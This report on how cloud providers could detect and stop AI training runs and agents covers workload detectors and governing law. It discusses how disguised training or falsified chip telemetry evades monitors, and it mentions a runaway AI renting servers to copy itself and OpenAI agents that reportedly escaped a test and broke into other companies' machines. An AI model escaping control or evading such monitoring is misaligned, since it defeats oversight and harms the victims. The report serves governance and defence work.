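Rules on training powerful models are hard to enforce if nobody can tell when training is happening. Training has a distinctive pattern of computation and power use. During training, a chip runs an example through the model, works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Inference, which means using a finished model, needs only the forward step. When thousands of chips train one model together, they also stop to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly.

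*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliable classification of workloads as an open research question. Three teams tested ways to classify workloads in 2026, each measuring farther from the chip than the last. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips report once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables and sampled it ten million times a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one slow meter on a whole building's power supply would be enough.

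| Study | Test conditions | Main result | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from laptops to data centres | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from everything else, with 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, on one H200 | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
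| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power data only | At least 96% detected in five-minute windows, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected within a day, with 0.1% false alarms per run |

These are good results, and the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The disguise that worked best against the building's meter nearly doubled the computation needed to train a small model equally well.

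The results may not carry over to a commercial cloud. Rahman and Tajdari assume a customer who controls their own programs but not the host's operating system, which fits managed containers. A customer with a bare-metal server or a virtual machine often controls the driver that reports the chip's readings, and could falsify them. A probe on the cable avoids that problem, but it would be better suited to an outside inspector who distrusts the cloud company than to a company with hundreds of thousands of chips to watch. The building's meter is cheap, but it responds to any workload with a suitable rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues warn that some honest inference, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, could set it off.

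*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects higher numerical precision as a sign of training, because some developers train large models at low precision. It suggests watching for changes to the model's parameters in memory instead, but that would bring the provider much closer to the customer's data.

The distinction between training a model and using it may also matter less in future. Ansari points out that models now gain ability from fine-tuning and from extra computation during use, so a rule that covers only large training runs will miss some of these gains. The distinction also doesn't show whether the work is harmful, since a hospital adapting a model to its own records and a criminal removing a model's refusals are both doing training.

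### Agent or ordinary program?

Agents are harder to spot than training runs, because an agent's harness needs very little computing power when its model runs elsewhere. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code used on average about 8% to 13% of one processor core across 144 programming tasks. Its memory use stayed around 185 megabytes, apart from bursts of a second or two that could reach four gigabytes. The ordinary cloud services in the comparison use memory much more evenly.

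Those bursts came mostly from the tools, such as a program's test suite. A person running the same tests by hand would cause them too, so a provider that treated them as a sign of an agent could be wrong. Zheng and colleagues wanted to share memory more efficiently between agents, and did not test whether the bursts could identify one.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that behaviour alone can never show whether a program is an AI agent. Every agent has what they call a behavioural twin, the same program connected to a service that isn't AI. Ordinary software can also behave like an agent. For example, a software installer contacts a remote server and then runs commands. On one Windows workstation, they ran 12 artificial agents, their twins and some ordinary software. Two rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. A detector that also checked which service each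 program was contacting flagged none of the twins and caught every agent in most of the runs. The test was very small, but the argument doesn't depend on its size.

A cloud provider can make a version of that check, because it can see the addresses its customers' machines contact. A server that contacts OpenAI every few seconds is probably using a language model, but it may be running an ordinary customer-service chatbot rather than an agent. The provider will also miss agents that reach their model through an intermediary with an unfamiliar address, or that run a downloaded model on the same machine.

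Traffic patterns may help a cloud provider detect AI agents. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that agents leave recognisable patterns in the size and timing of encrypted messages. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) notes that similar methods for identifying websites worked well in laboratories, but changing networks and deliberate countermeasures can make them less reliable in real use.

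Even a perfect agent detector might not reveal what an agent was doing. The shopkeeper's agent would produce almost the same traffic whether it ordered five coffee machines or five hundred.

### Reports from outside

A provider therefore has to rely on victims for most of what it learns about harm. Someone whose server is attacked from a rented AWS server can send AWS that server's IP address, the time of the attack and the relevant log lines. AWS investigates and passes messages between the two sides, but it shares information only with permission from whoever controls the server, so the victim may never learn who that is. If the customer doesn't answer an abuse notice within 24 hours, AWS may block the resources or suspend the account. This deadline is reasonable for a company whose server has been hijacked, but an AI agent can do a lot in that time.

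Outside reports can also help a provider interpret its own records. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft investigated without opening the customer's files. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had examined its accounts, internal documents and staff messages. It found evidence supporting parts of the story, including information about the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, and then disabled some of the unit's services. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access. Without the article, the unit's storage use would probably have looked like that of any other large customer.

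Outsiders can usually see less than the cloud provider can. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines how investigators could detect runaway AI from public information, concludes that there is almost no way to observe an agent that a company runs in the cloud, because billing and chip-use records stay private unless somebody leaks them.

### The four roles

Heim and colleagues proposed that providers use what they know in four roles. The table also shows how far providers had adopted each role by late 2026.

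| Role | Task | Data needed | Adopted since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Access logs and the state of hardware and firmware | Confidential computing is on sale for AI chips |
| Record keeper | Keep basic facts about who used what | Identity, billing and chip use | Already routine for billing; AWS also stores prompts to Claude Fable for up to 30 days |
| Verifier | Check that customers are who they say they are and do what they declared | Identity documents, the customer's declaration, and readings from chips and networks | NVIDIA plans compulsory location software for newer cloud companies; no large provider seems to have announced workload checks for safety |
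| Enforcer | Limit or cut off customers who break rules | A confirmed violation and the account behind it | Suspension is routine, though mostly for spam, hacking and unpaid bills |

The verifier's role would change current practice most. Under the proposal, a customer who wanted enough chips to train a leading model would first prove their identity and state what the chips were for. The provider would use an automatic classifier to check that statement against the machines' behaviour, and staff would follow up doubtful cases. Since the provider can't see the customer's code or data, it couldn't confirm details such as which data the customer trained on. For the same reason, it could block an account but not a particular model.

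Heim and colleagues deliberately limited the scheme to the few companies that use enormous amounts of computing power. This keeps the burden small and protects ordinary customers' privacy. It also means the scheme would do little about agents, because a harness on a cheap rented server would never use enough computing power to be covered.

### Why most flagged customers would be innocent

Extending automatic checks to small customers would create a different problem, because most of the customers flagged would be innocent. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers running agents, and 20 of them use their agents to attack other companies. If its detector catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 19 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. These rates are invented, but close to the best laboratory results for the easier task of spotting training.

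The detector flags 19 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so fewer than 2% of the flagged customers are attackers. A provider that suspended everyone flagged would suspend roughly 53 innocent customers for each attacker.

If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the detector would still flag about 100 innocent customers along with the 19 attackers. For half the flags to be right, it could flag only about one in 5,000 innocent customers. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator, and for agents the limit would have to be far stricter.

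Frequent checks wrongly flag more customers. If the detector runs every day and its mistakes are random, a 1% daily false-alarm rate will flag about a quarter of innocent customers at least once a month. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by adding up the evidence from many short windows and setting one false-alarm rate for the whole period.

A second, unrelated source of evidence usually helps more. Suppose victims have complained about 12 of the 19 flagged attackers and have mistakenly complained about 5 of the flagged innocent customers. If the provider acts only on customers with both a flag and a complaint, it acts against 17 customers, 12 of them attackers. It also misses 8 of the original 20 attackers, including any whose victims haven't noticed yet.

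### From throttling to termination

A provider that is unsure has milder options than closing an account.

| Action | What the provider does | Harm to other users | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Slows the machine or network, or lowers the customer's quota | The customer's own users get slow service or errors | The agent keeps running and may overwrite its logs |
| Isolate | Blocks network connections but leaves the machine on | Anything the machine serves to others goes offline | Memory and disk survive, but programs inside can still delete files |
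| Preserve | Copies the disk, and the memory where it can | No interruption, but the copy may hold bystanders' private data | Keeps the state at that moment, while the harm continues |
| Suspend | Stops the machines or locks the account | Everything the customer hosts may stop, including unrelated services | Disks usually survive; memory is lost unless somebody copied it |
| Terminate | Closes the account and eventually deletes its data | Users may lose the service and their data for good | Destroys whatever nobody has copied |

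A wrongful suspension can cause damage far beyond the suspended account. Railway, which hosts other developers' software, spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud, according to The Stack. On 19 May 2026, an automated system at Google suspended Railway's account. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reported that Google gave no warning, that the same action hit several other accounts, and that Railway's platform, with 3 million users, was down for eight hours. Railway's own *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) calls the suspension a mistake and explains that the failure spread to machines outside Google's cloud once their saved network routes expired, because part of the system that directed traffic was at Google.

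Throttling can cause trouble too. Railway's founder blamed an earlier incident, in 2023, on Google automatically lowering the company's quota.

Stopping an agent's machine also destroys useful evidence. Zheng and colleagues note that killing an agent's container loses the context the model has built up, which may be the best record of what the agent was trying to do. Linux can freeze a group of programs instead of killing them, so a provider that runs managed containers could pause an agent and copy its memory. The provider can do the same to a virtual machine through the hypervisor, but if the machine uses confidential computing, the copy will be encrypted. On a bare-metal server, the provider controls little besides the network and the power, so isolating the machine is usually the best it can do without the customer's help.

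When a detector's flag is the only evidence, the provider should probably do no more than save a copy and contact the customer. A matching complaint from a victim justifies isolating the machine at once, because a mistake would disconnect only one server for a few hours. Suspending the whole account makes sense when the customer doesn't reply or seems to be the attacker, but Google's system suspended Railway's account as its first step.

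## What the law now asks of infrastructure providers

When a cloud company suspends an account after an abuse complaint, it is usually enforcing its own contract. Very little AI law requires such suspensions. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and policies on AI and found binding provisions for stopping a system or service in only seven. None of the provisions in force covers the servers a deployment runs on, the chips inside them or the power supply. Nearly all of infrastructure providers' legal duties come from laws written to address illegal content, network security and exports.

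### How Perez counted

A provision counted if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required developers to build in a means of halting. The halt could apply to a running system or to a service. These seven instruments qualified, although some of their provisions do not apply yet:

| Instrument | Who can or must act | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's user or provider, national authorities, or the European Commission | Use of a high-risk system, or the supply of a system or model |
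| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, users and service providers, at a government agency's request | A system that threatens imminent harm to people |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The operator, on a minister's order after an investigation | Supply of a system that breaches safety duties |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers after a serious incident, or a state agency | The system |
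| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | The provider or a regulator | Illegal output, or the whole service |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | The provider, on finding a major security threat, or a regulator | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider, within 96 hours | One licensee's use, if the licensee disabled the labelling of AI output |

Korea's older act comes closest to covering infrastructure providers, because an agency can send its request to anyone who provides "intelligent information services". A cloud company that offers a hosted model might fit that description, but one that only rents out servers probably would not.

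Perez's survey leaves out measures that suspend a single user while the system keeps running for everyone else. That makes sense in a study of how to stop systems, but suspending one customer is the main thing a hosting company can do. The survey also covers only instruments whose core purpose is to govern AI, so it excludes general laws on hosting, cybersecurity and exports.

The figure of seven in forty understates how common binding stop provisions are in AI law. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and about a dozen are standards, company policies or pledges, most of which are not binding. Nearly half of the remaining fifteen contain a binding stop provision. The gap at the infrastructure layer exists under either count.

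### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has no role called "host". Most of its duties fall on providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and supply it under their own name, and on deployers, who use a system in their work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another firm's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately, and the provider of each is responsible for it.

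The Act's requirements depend largely on what the agent does. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the shopkeeper's agent that bought hundreds of coffee machines would not be, so the Act would require little of anyone involved in that case.

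A hosting company's role changes with how closely it involves itself in a recruitment agent of this kind:

| What the hosting company does | Likely role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a server to the recruitment firm | None | None under the AI Act |
| Supplies a tool or service that the agent's provider builds in | Component supplier | Agree in writing what information, access and help it will give |
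| Resells the agent under the developer's name | Distributor | Check the required marking and instructions; withhold a system it believes breaks the rules |
| Sells the agent under its own name | Provider | Supply a way to stop it, document it, and correct, disable or withdraw it if it breaks the rules |
| Uses the agent to hire its own staff | Deployer | Assign people to oversee it, keep the logs it controls, and suspend use if it presents a risk |

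Article 25 requires a component supplier to have an agreement with the agent's provider that covers whatever the provider needs to comply with the Act. It is unclear whether plain server rental counts as a "service" under this article. The Act's preamble gives model training, testing and integration into software as examples, which suggests that lawmakers had closer involvement in mind. Free and open-source tools are exempt, so NVIDIA would probably not need such an agreement with a company that builds OpenShell into its product.

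Perez points out that Article 25 does not cover what these companies owe each other when somebody has to stop the system. A careful provider could still negotiate a promise from the hosting company to, for example, freeze a machine within ten minutes of a request and keep a copy of the disk.

Article 25 can also move duties away from the company best able to carry them out. If a hosting company puts its own name on a recruitment agent that the original developer still runs, the hosting company replaces the developer as that system's provider, even though only the developer can switch the agent off. The developer must give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, but mainly for conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the rules before it goes on sale.

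When something goes wrong, the Act mostly requires companies to notify each other. A deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider and the national authority. It has no duty to tell the company whose servers the agent runs on. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or ten if somebody has died. Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which the parties are told about a problem but not the order in which they act, and requires nobody to confirm that the system has stopped.

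Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, days before the main high-risk rules were due to start, and the amendment took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, from 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026), and to AI inside products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Act's "stop button" will therefore not be compulsory for at least another year.

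This delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amazon and Google count as model providers under these rules because they sell their own models as well as other companies'.

### Hosting protection and cloud security in Europe

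The AI Act leaves in place the protection that hosting companies have under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. A hosting company is not liable for illegal material a customer stores if the company doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. This protection covers cloud services and web hosting.

It also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor customers or look for signs of illegal activity. A member state could not order every cloud company to scan all its customers' servers for malicious agents. An authority can still order a company to act against particular illegal material. A company does not lose its protection just because it searches voluntarily.

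A victim's complaint therefore matters legally as well as practically. If a hospital reports that a rented server is attacking it, the hosting company can no longer claim it didn't know. Hosting companies must provide a way to send such notices. They must also tell the authorities if they learn of anything suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

The law protects companies from liability for stored "information", a word that suits a libellous web page better than an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computer systems. A court could treat the agent's code as the illegal information, or it could decide that the protection does not cover what a running program does.

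Cloud and data centre companies also have security duties under NIS2, a 2022 EU directive that member states turn into national law. They must manage risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. These duties would clearly apply if an agent escaped from its virtual machine and reached other customers' data. But if the agent stays on its rented server and attacks a company elsewhere, the cloud provider may have no incident to report, because its own service may still be working normally.

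Makers of operating systems have duties under a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main requirements apply from December 2027. Nannini and colleagues report that a European standards body is drafting seventeen security standards under the act, including one for operating systems. A more secure kernel would be harder for an agent to break out of, but the law is meant to keep attackers out of products and doesn't require an operating system to supervise agents.

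### American rules on who may rent chips

The United States has gone further than Europe in regulating who uses a data centre, mainly to keep computing power from China. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, decided in 2009 that US export rules did not cover computing power provided through a cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For years, a Chinese company that could not import NVIDIA's best chips could therefore rent them in another country.

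A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. BIS (2026) presented it as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers data centres serving companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

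"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, which stops an operator from staying under the limit by splitting a customer's work across several buildings.

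The licence requirement applies to the chips and covers later changes in how a data centre uses them. An operator that bought chips for European customers would need a licence before renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company, even if someone else had imported the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements contestable.

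Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A data centre therefore cannot protect itself by never asking who owns its customer. An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, similarly requires buyers in China who want certain chips to run "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using those chips remotely.

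The November rule is the closest American law comes to a know-your-customer duty for AI computing, but it has little to do with safeguards. A French company can rent 10,000 H100s to run a model that refuses no requests, while a Chinese hospital chain may be unable to rent 800 to read X-rays. The June order on Claude Fable 5 also used export law, and was addressed to Anthropic, not the cloud providers that resold the model.

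In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from a January 2021 executive order, and the training reports came from the 2023 order that President Trump later rescinded. The department seems not to have issued a final rule, so American cloud companies still have no general legal duty to find out who is renting their servers.

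BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, warned cloud companies that if they helped certain foreign firms train the most advanced models, they might be aiding an illegal export of the resulting weights. The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally removed most of it, including the export category for model weights that the warning depended on.

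### Liability for what customers do

A law can also influence infrastructure providers indirectly, by making them pay for harm they could have prevented, but American law mostly doesn't do this.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a customer's agent posts a false accusation from a rented server, the hosting company has a strong defence against a libel claim. The defence is less certain if the agent breaks into a bank's computers, because the bank would be complaining that the company kept a dangerous program running, which is not obviously a complaint about publishing. Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

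In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court limited service providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement. Music companies had repeatedly notified Cox, an internet provider, that particular subscribers were downloading songs illegally. Cox kept many of them connected, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Court threw out the award. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, which a claimant can show by proving that the provider encouraged it or tailored its service to it. Knowing that particular customers would go on infringing was not enough.

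All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected to the majority's reasoning. Copyright law already gave internet companies a safe harbour from liability if they had a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Sotomayor argued that companies would have little reason to keep such policies if they faced no realistic risk of liability without them.

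If a customer's agent copied and sold films from a rented server, and the hosting company ignored ten complaints, *Cox* suggests that the studios could not make the company pay. In Europe, the company would probably lose its immunity for ignoring those complaints, but the studios would still need a national law that made it liable.

*Cox* applies only to copyright, so it does not settle who pays when an agent commits fraud or breaks into a network. The Court took a similar approach in *Twitter v. Taamneh* in 2023, when it refused to hold social media companies liable for an Islamic State attack merely because the group used their services. A victim seeking compensation from a hosting company would probably have to show that the company did more than keep the server running.

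Congress is mainly considering liability for developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that legal experts doubt existing law covers agents. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

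### Two proposals for compulsory shutdown

California came close to putting safety duties on data centres in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill is best known for its rules on developers, but it also covered anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at the precision commonly used for training.

The cluster's operator would have had duties whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. That meant a model needing more than 10²⁶ operations and costing over $100 million. The operator would have had to:

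- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- log the IP addresses from which the customer connected, and when
- keep these records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

Current law lacks the last duty, which would have legally required the company that physically controls the machines to maintain an off switch. Like the scheme Heim and colleagues proposed, this duty would have applied to only a handful of companies and missed agents on cheap rented servers. Perez credits the bill with recognising that stopping a system can also cause harm, because it required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

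Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. These objections do not apply to requiring cluster operators to have an off switch, which would be useful whatever the model was doing.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would cover developers above set levels of computing power and revenue, but not infrastructure providers. Those developers would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off a user, block a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down altogether. After a defined type of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take proportionate action.

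Some details are well designed. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data so that the incident could be investigated. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force during the review. Perez notes two weaknesses: the Secretary could not act until an incident had occurred, and an order would have no time limit or conditions for switching the system back on.

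The bill would work best for hosted models. If somebody used a downloaded model on a rented server to attack hospitals, the hosting company could stop it, but the bill would not cover that company unless it was also a large developer. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes it first.

### Duties on operating systems and app stores

Lawmakers have been more willing to regulate infrastructure when the task is simple. California's AB 1043, signed in October 2025, applies to companies that make or control operating systems for phones, computers and other general-purpose devices. As signed, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The operating system must collect the user's age or date of birth at account setup and provide the user's age group to any app that requests it. There are four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adult.

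App developers must request this signal, and the law then treats them as knowing the user's age group. For example, the developer of a companion chatbot could no longer claim it didn't know a user was twelve. Violations can cost up to $2,500 per affected child, or $7,500 if intentional.

AB 1043 doesn't require the operating system to verify a user's age, so a child who sets up a new phone alone can enter a false one. On an unlocked computer, the owner can also alter the age signal or remove the feature. The law should work reasonably well when a parent sets up a locked phone for a child, because the parent wants the signal to be right and the child can't easily change it.

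China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026 and require app stores to refuse or delist apps that break them. Perez did not count this as a stop provision because it affects which apps a store offers rather than the service itself. Delisting makes it harder for an app to gain users, but people who have already installed it can keep using it until the provider or a regulator shuts the service down.

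Both duties are practical for the companies that have to carry them out. Apple can pass on an age group without reading a child's messages, and a store can remove an app without inspecting anyone's phone. A cloud company would find it much harder to judge whether a customer's AI agent is attacking someone.

Websites that distribute models could carry out a removal duty like the one app stores have, since deleting a file takes seconds and the weights are already public. Chinese app stores must remove companion chatbots that break the rules, but Perez found no instrument addressed to model-hosting websites. None of the forty instruments would require Hugging Face to remove the weights of a model found to be unusually good at attacking hospitals.

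## Whether infrastructure providers should carry safety obligations

Suppose a criminal downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, trains away its refusals and runs it on rented servers to hack hospitals. Moonshot, the model's developer, cannot withdraw that copy or filter its output. Apart from the criminal, only the company renting out the servers can shut the model down, and none of the AI laws in force that Perez surveyed requires that company to be able to do so.

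### The case for a duty

Lawmakers mostly regulate developers, which works as long as the developer runs the model. Once the weights are public, fining the developer doesn't stop anyone from running a copy, and whoever has a copy may have changed it so much that the developer's safety tests no longer apply. A hosting company can still shut down one of its machines, whatever model is on it, and can stop a runaway agent even if the agent's operator hasn't noticed anything wrong.

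There are also few companies to regulate, at least for the most powerful chips. Shortly before the US executive order of 2023, the technology blog Interconnected compared clouds with banks, which have long had to check their customers. The United States had more than 4,000 banks, but the blog named only seven American clouds that mattered for AI. Most of the large clouds already served banks and knew how to satisfy auditors.

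The worldwide market is also concentrated, but that helps American and European regulators less. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, surveyed the six companies that held most of the public cloud market in October 2023. Three of them (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) were Chinese.

### When to make a third party prevent a wrong

Being able to stop a harm doesn't automatically justify a legal duty to stop it. An electricity company could cut power to a criminal's servers, but few people would want it to investigate its customers.

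The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman offered a test in *Gatekeepers* (1986), an article on when the law should hold one party liable for failing to prevent another's wrong. A gatekeeper can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as a pharmacist does by turning away a forged prescription. In Kraakman's account, liability makes sense under four conditions:

- Punishing wrongdoers directly does not deter enough of them.
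- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to act.
- The gatekeeper can prevent the wrong reliably, even if wrongdoers shop around for a more lenient one.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost.

The hospital attack meets the first condition, because the attacker may be anonymous or live in a country that won't extradite. It mostly meets the second, because the attacker pays the hosting company while the hospital bears the damage, although large cloud providers care about their reputations and do respond to complaints.

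Whether it meets the third depends on what the attacker needs. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 18 H100s. Relatively few companies rent out machines like that, and an attacker would struggle if they all refused. But a harness that calls a model hosted elsewhere runs on a server that costs a few dollars a month. If one host refused to rent one, the attacker could find another in an afternoon.

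The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. A company that rents out servers can see chips and traffic but not what customers use them for, and automatic detection would flag far more innocent customers than attackers. The company can act sensibly only when someone else, such as a victim or a court, supplies evidence.

Kraakman's test therefore supports requiring hosts to be able to stop a machine and to act on good outside evidence. It gives much less support to requiring them to search for wrongdoing. Kraakman drew a related distinction between bouncers, who keep wrongdoers out, and chaperones, who supervise a continuing relationship. A host acts as a bouncer when it checks identities at signup, but a duty to monitor use would make it a chaperone to every customer.

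### Customer checks for large buyers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) mainly proposes that providers screen their customers. The US government would set a threshold in total computing operations, which providers can work out from the chip-hours they already bill for. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile written by the government. The government could also require providers to refuse a customer. It would revise the threshold regularly, since developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation.

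Egan and Heim argued that rented computing power is easier to govern than exported chips, because a cloud company can limit a customer's use or cut off access at any time, while an exporter cannot recall a chip. They also argued that the scheme doesn't require sacrificing privacy, because providers already have the usage figures. Their privacy argument works well for usage data but is weaker for identity, since ordinary billing doesn't require a passport or a list of the company's owners. Reporting also sends the government information that would otherwise have stayed with the provider.

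They note in a footnote that verifying every customer is a real person or company could also stop a runaway AI system from renting servers to run copies of itself. This scenario seems less far-fetched than it may have in 2023, because OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July 2026. However, a customer check would not have stopped those agents from breaking into other companies' machines.

The Commerce Department included part of the idea in its 2024 proposal for identity checks on foreign customers, but it seems never to have finalized the rule.

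Egan and Heim limited their proposal to the development of frontier models and left the use of finished models for later. That limit matters for the hospital attack because eighteen H100s running without pause for 30 days can perform at most about 4.7 × 10²² operations, roughly one two-thousandth of the 10²⁶ that triggered reporting under the 2023 executive order. A scheme with that threshold would not detect the attacker.

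The blog Interconnected supported customer checks but argued against using a computing threshold to trigger them, because a regulator would want to know about a terrorist group running even a tiny job. It suggested comparing clouds' customer lists with the government's existing sanctions lists, which would cost little and catch careless offenders. It also proposed an automatic report whenever an unknown new customer started using AI chips, though this would flag a large share of the country's start-ups.

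### Microsoft's December 2026 proposal

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft asked Congress to pass an AI safety law in the first half of 2027. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for checks at several points in the supply chain on anyone obtaining "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk capabilities. Providers would have to find out who ultimately controls that access, then watch for signs of a hijacked account, evasion or serious misuse. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* reports that Microsoft modelled the checks on anti-money-laundering rules and wants them to cover intermediaries. Large providers would share their tools with small ones.

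Microsoft also wants each AI agent to have its own identity, an accountable owner and only the permissions its task requires, with limits enforced by controls outside the model. The most consequential systems would need an externally controlled "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity. A brake controlled by the firm running the agent would restrain only the agent, but a cloud company or regulator could also use it against the firm.

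Microsoft's proposal relies heavily on cloud providers to deal with open-weight models. The company wants to exempt these models from compulsory government testing, to spare small developers rules they cannot meet, according to *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026). KBY Technologies says the exemption covers open-weight models below the frontier, which might well include Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented customer checks as an extra layer of protection for such models.

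Those checks would miss the hospital attacker if "frontier-scale" means the amount of computing needed to train a leading model. Catching people who misuse open models would require lowering the threshold to about three standard servers with eight AI chips each. Many universities and start-ups rent that much, so the scheme would no longer be a light burden on a few very large companies.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in the result because it rents out servers, sells other companies' models and develops its own. The News International points out that open-weight models create business for cloud providers by spreading demand for computing beyond a few big developers. A law that exempted those models from testing and made cloud providers check the people running them would suit Microsoft. Endicott (2026) wrote in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*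 that the campaign looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals".

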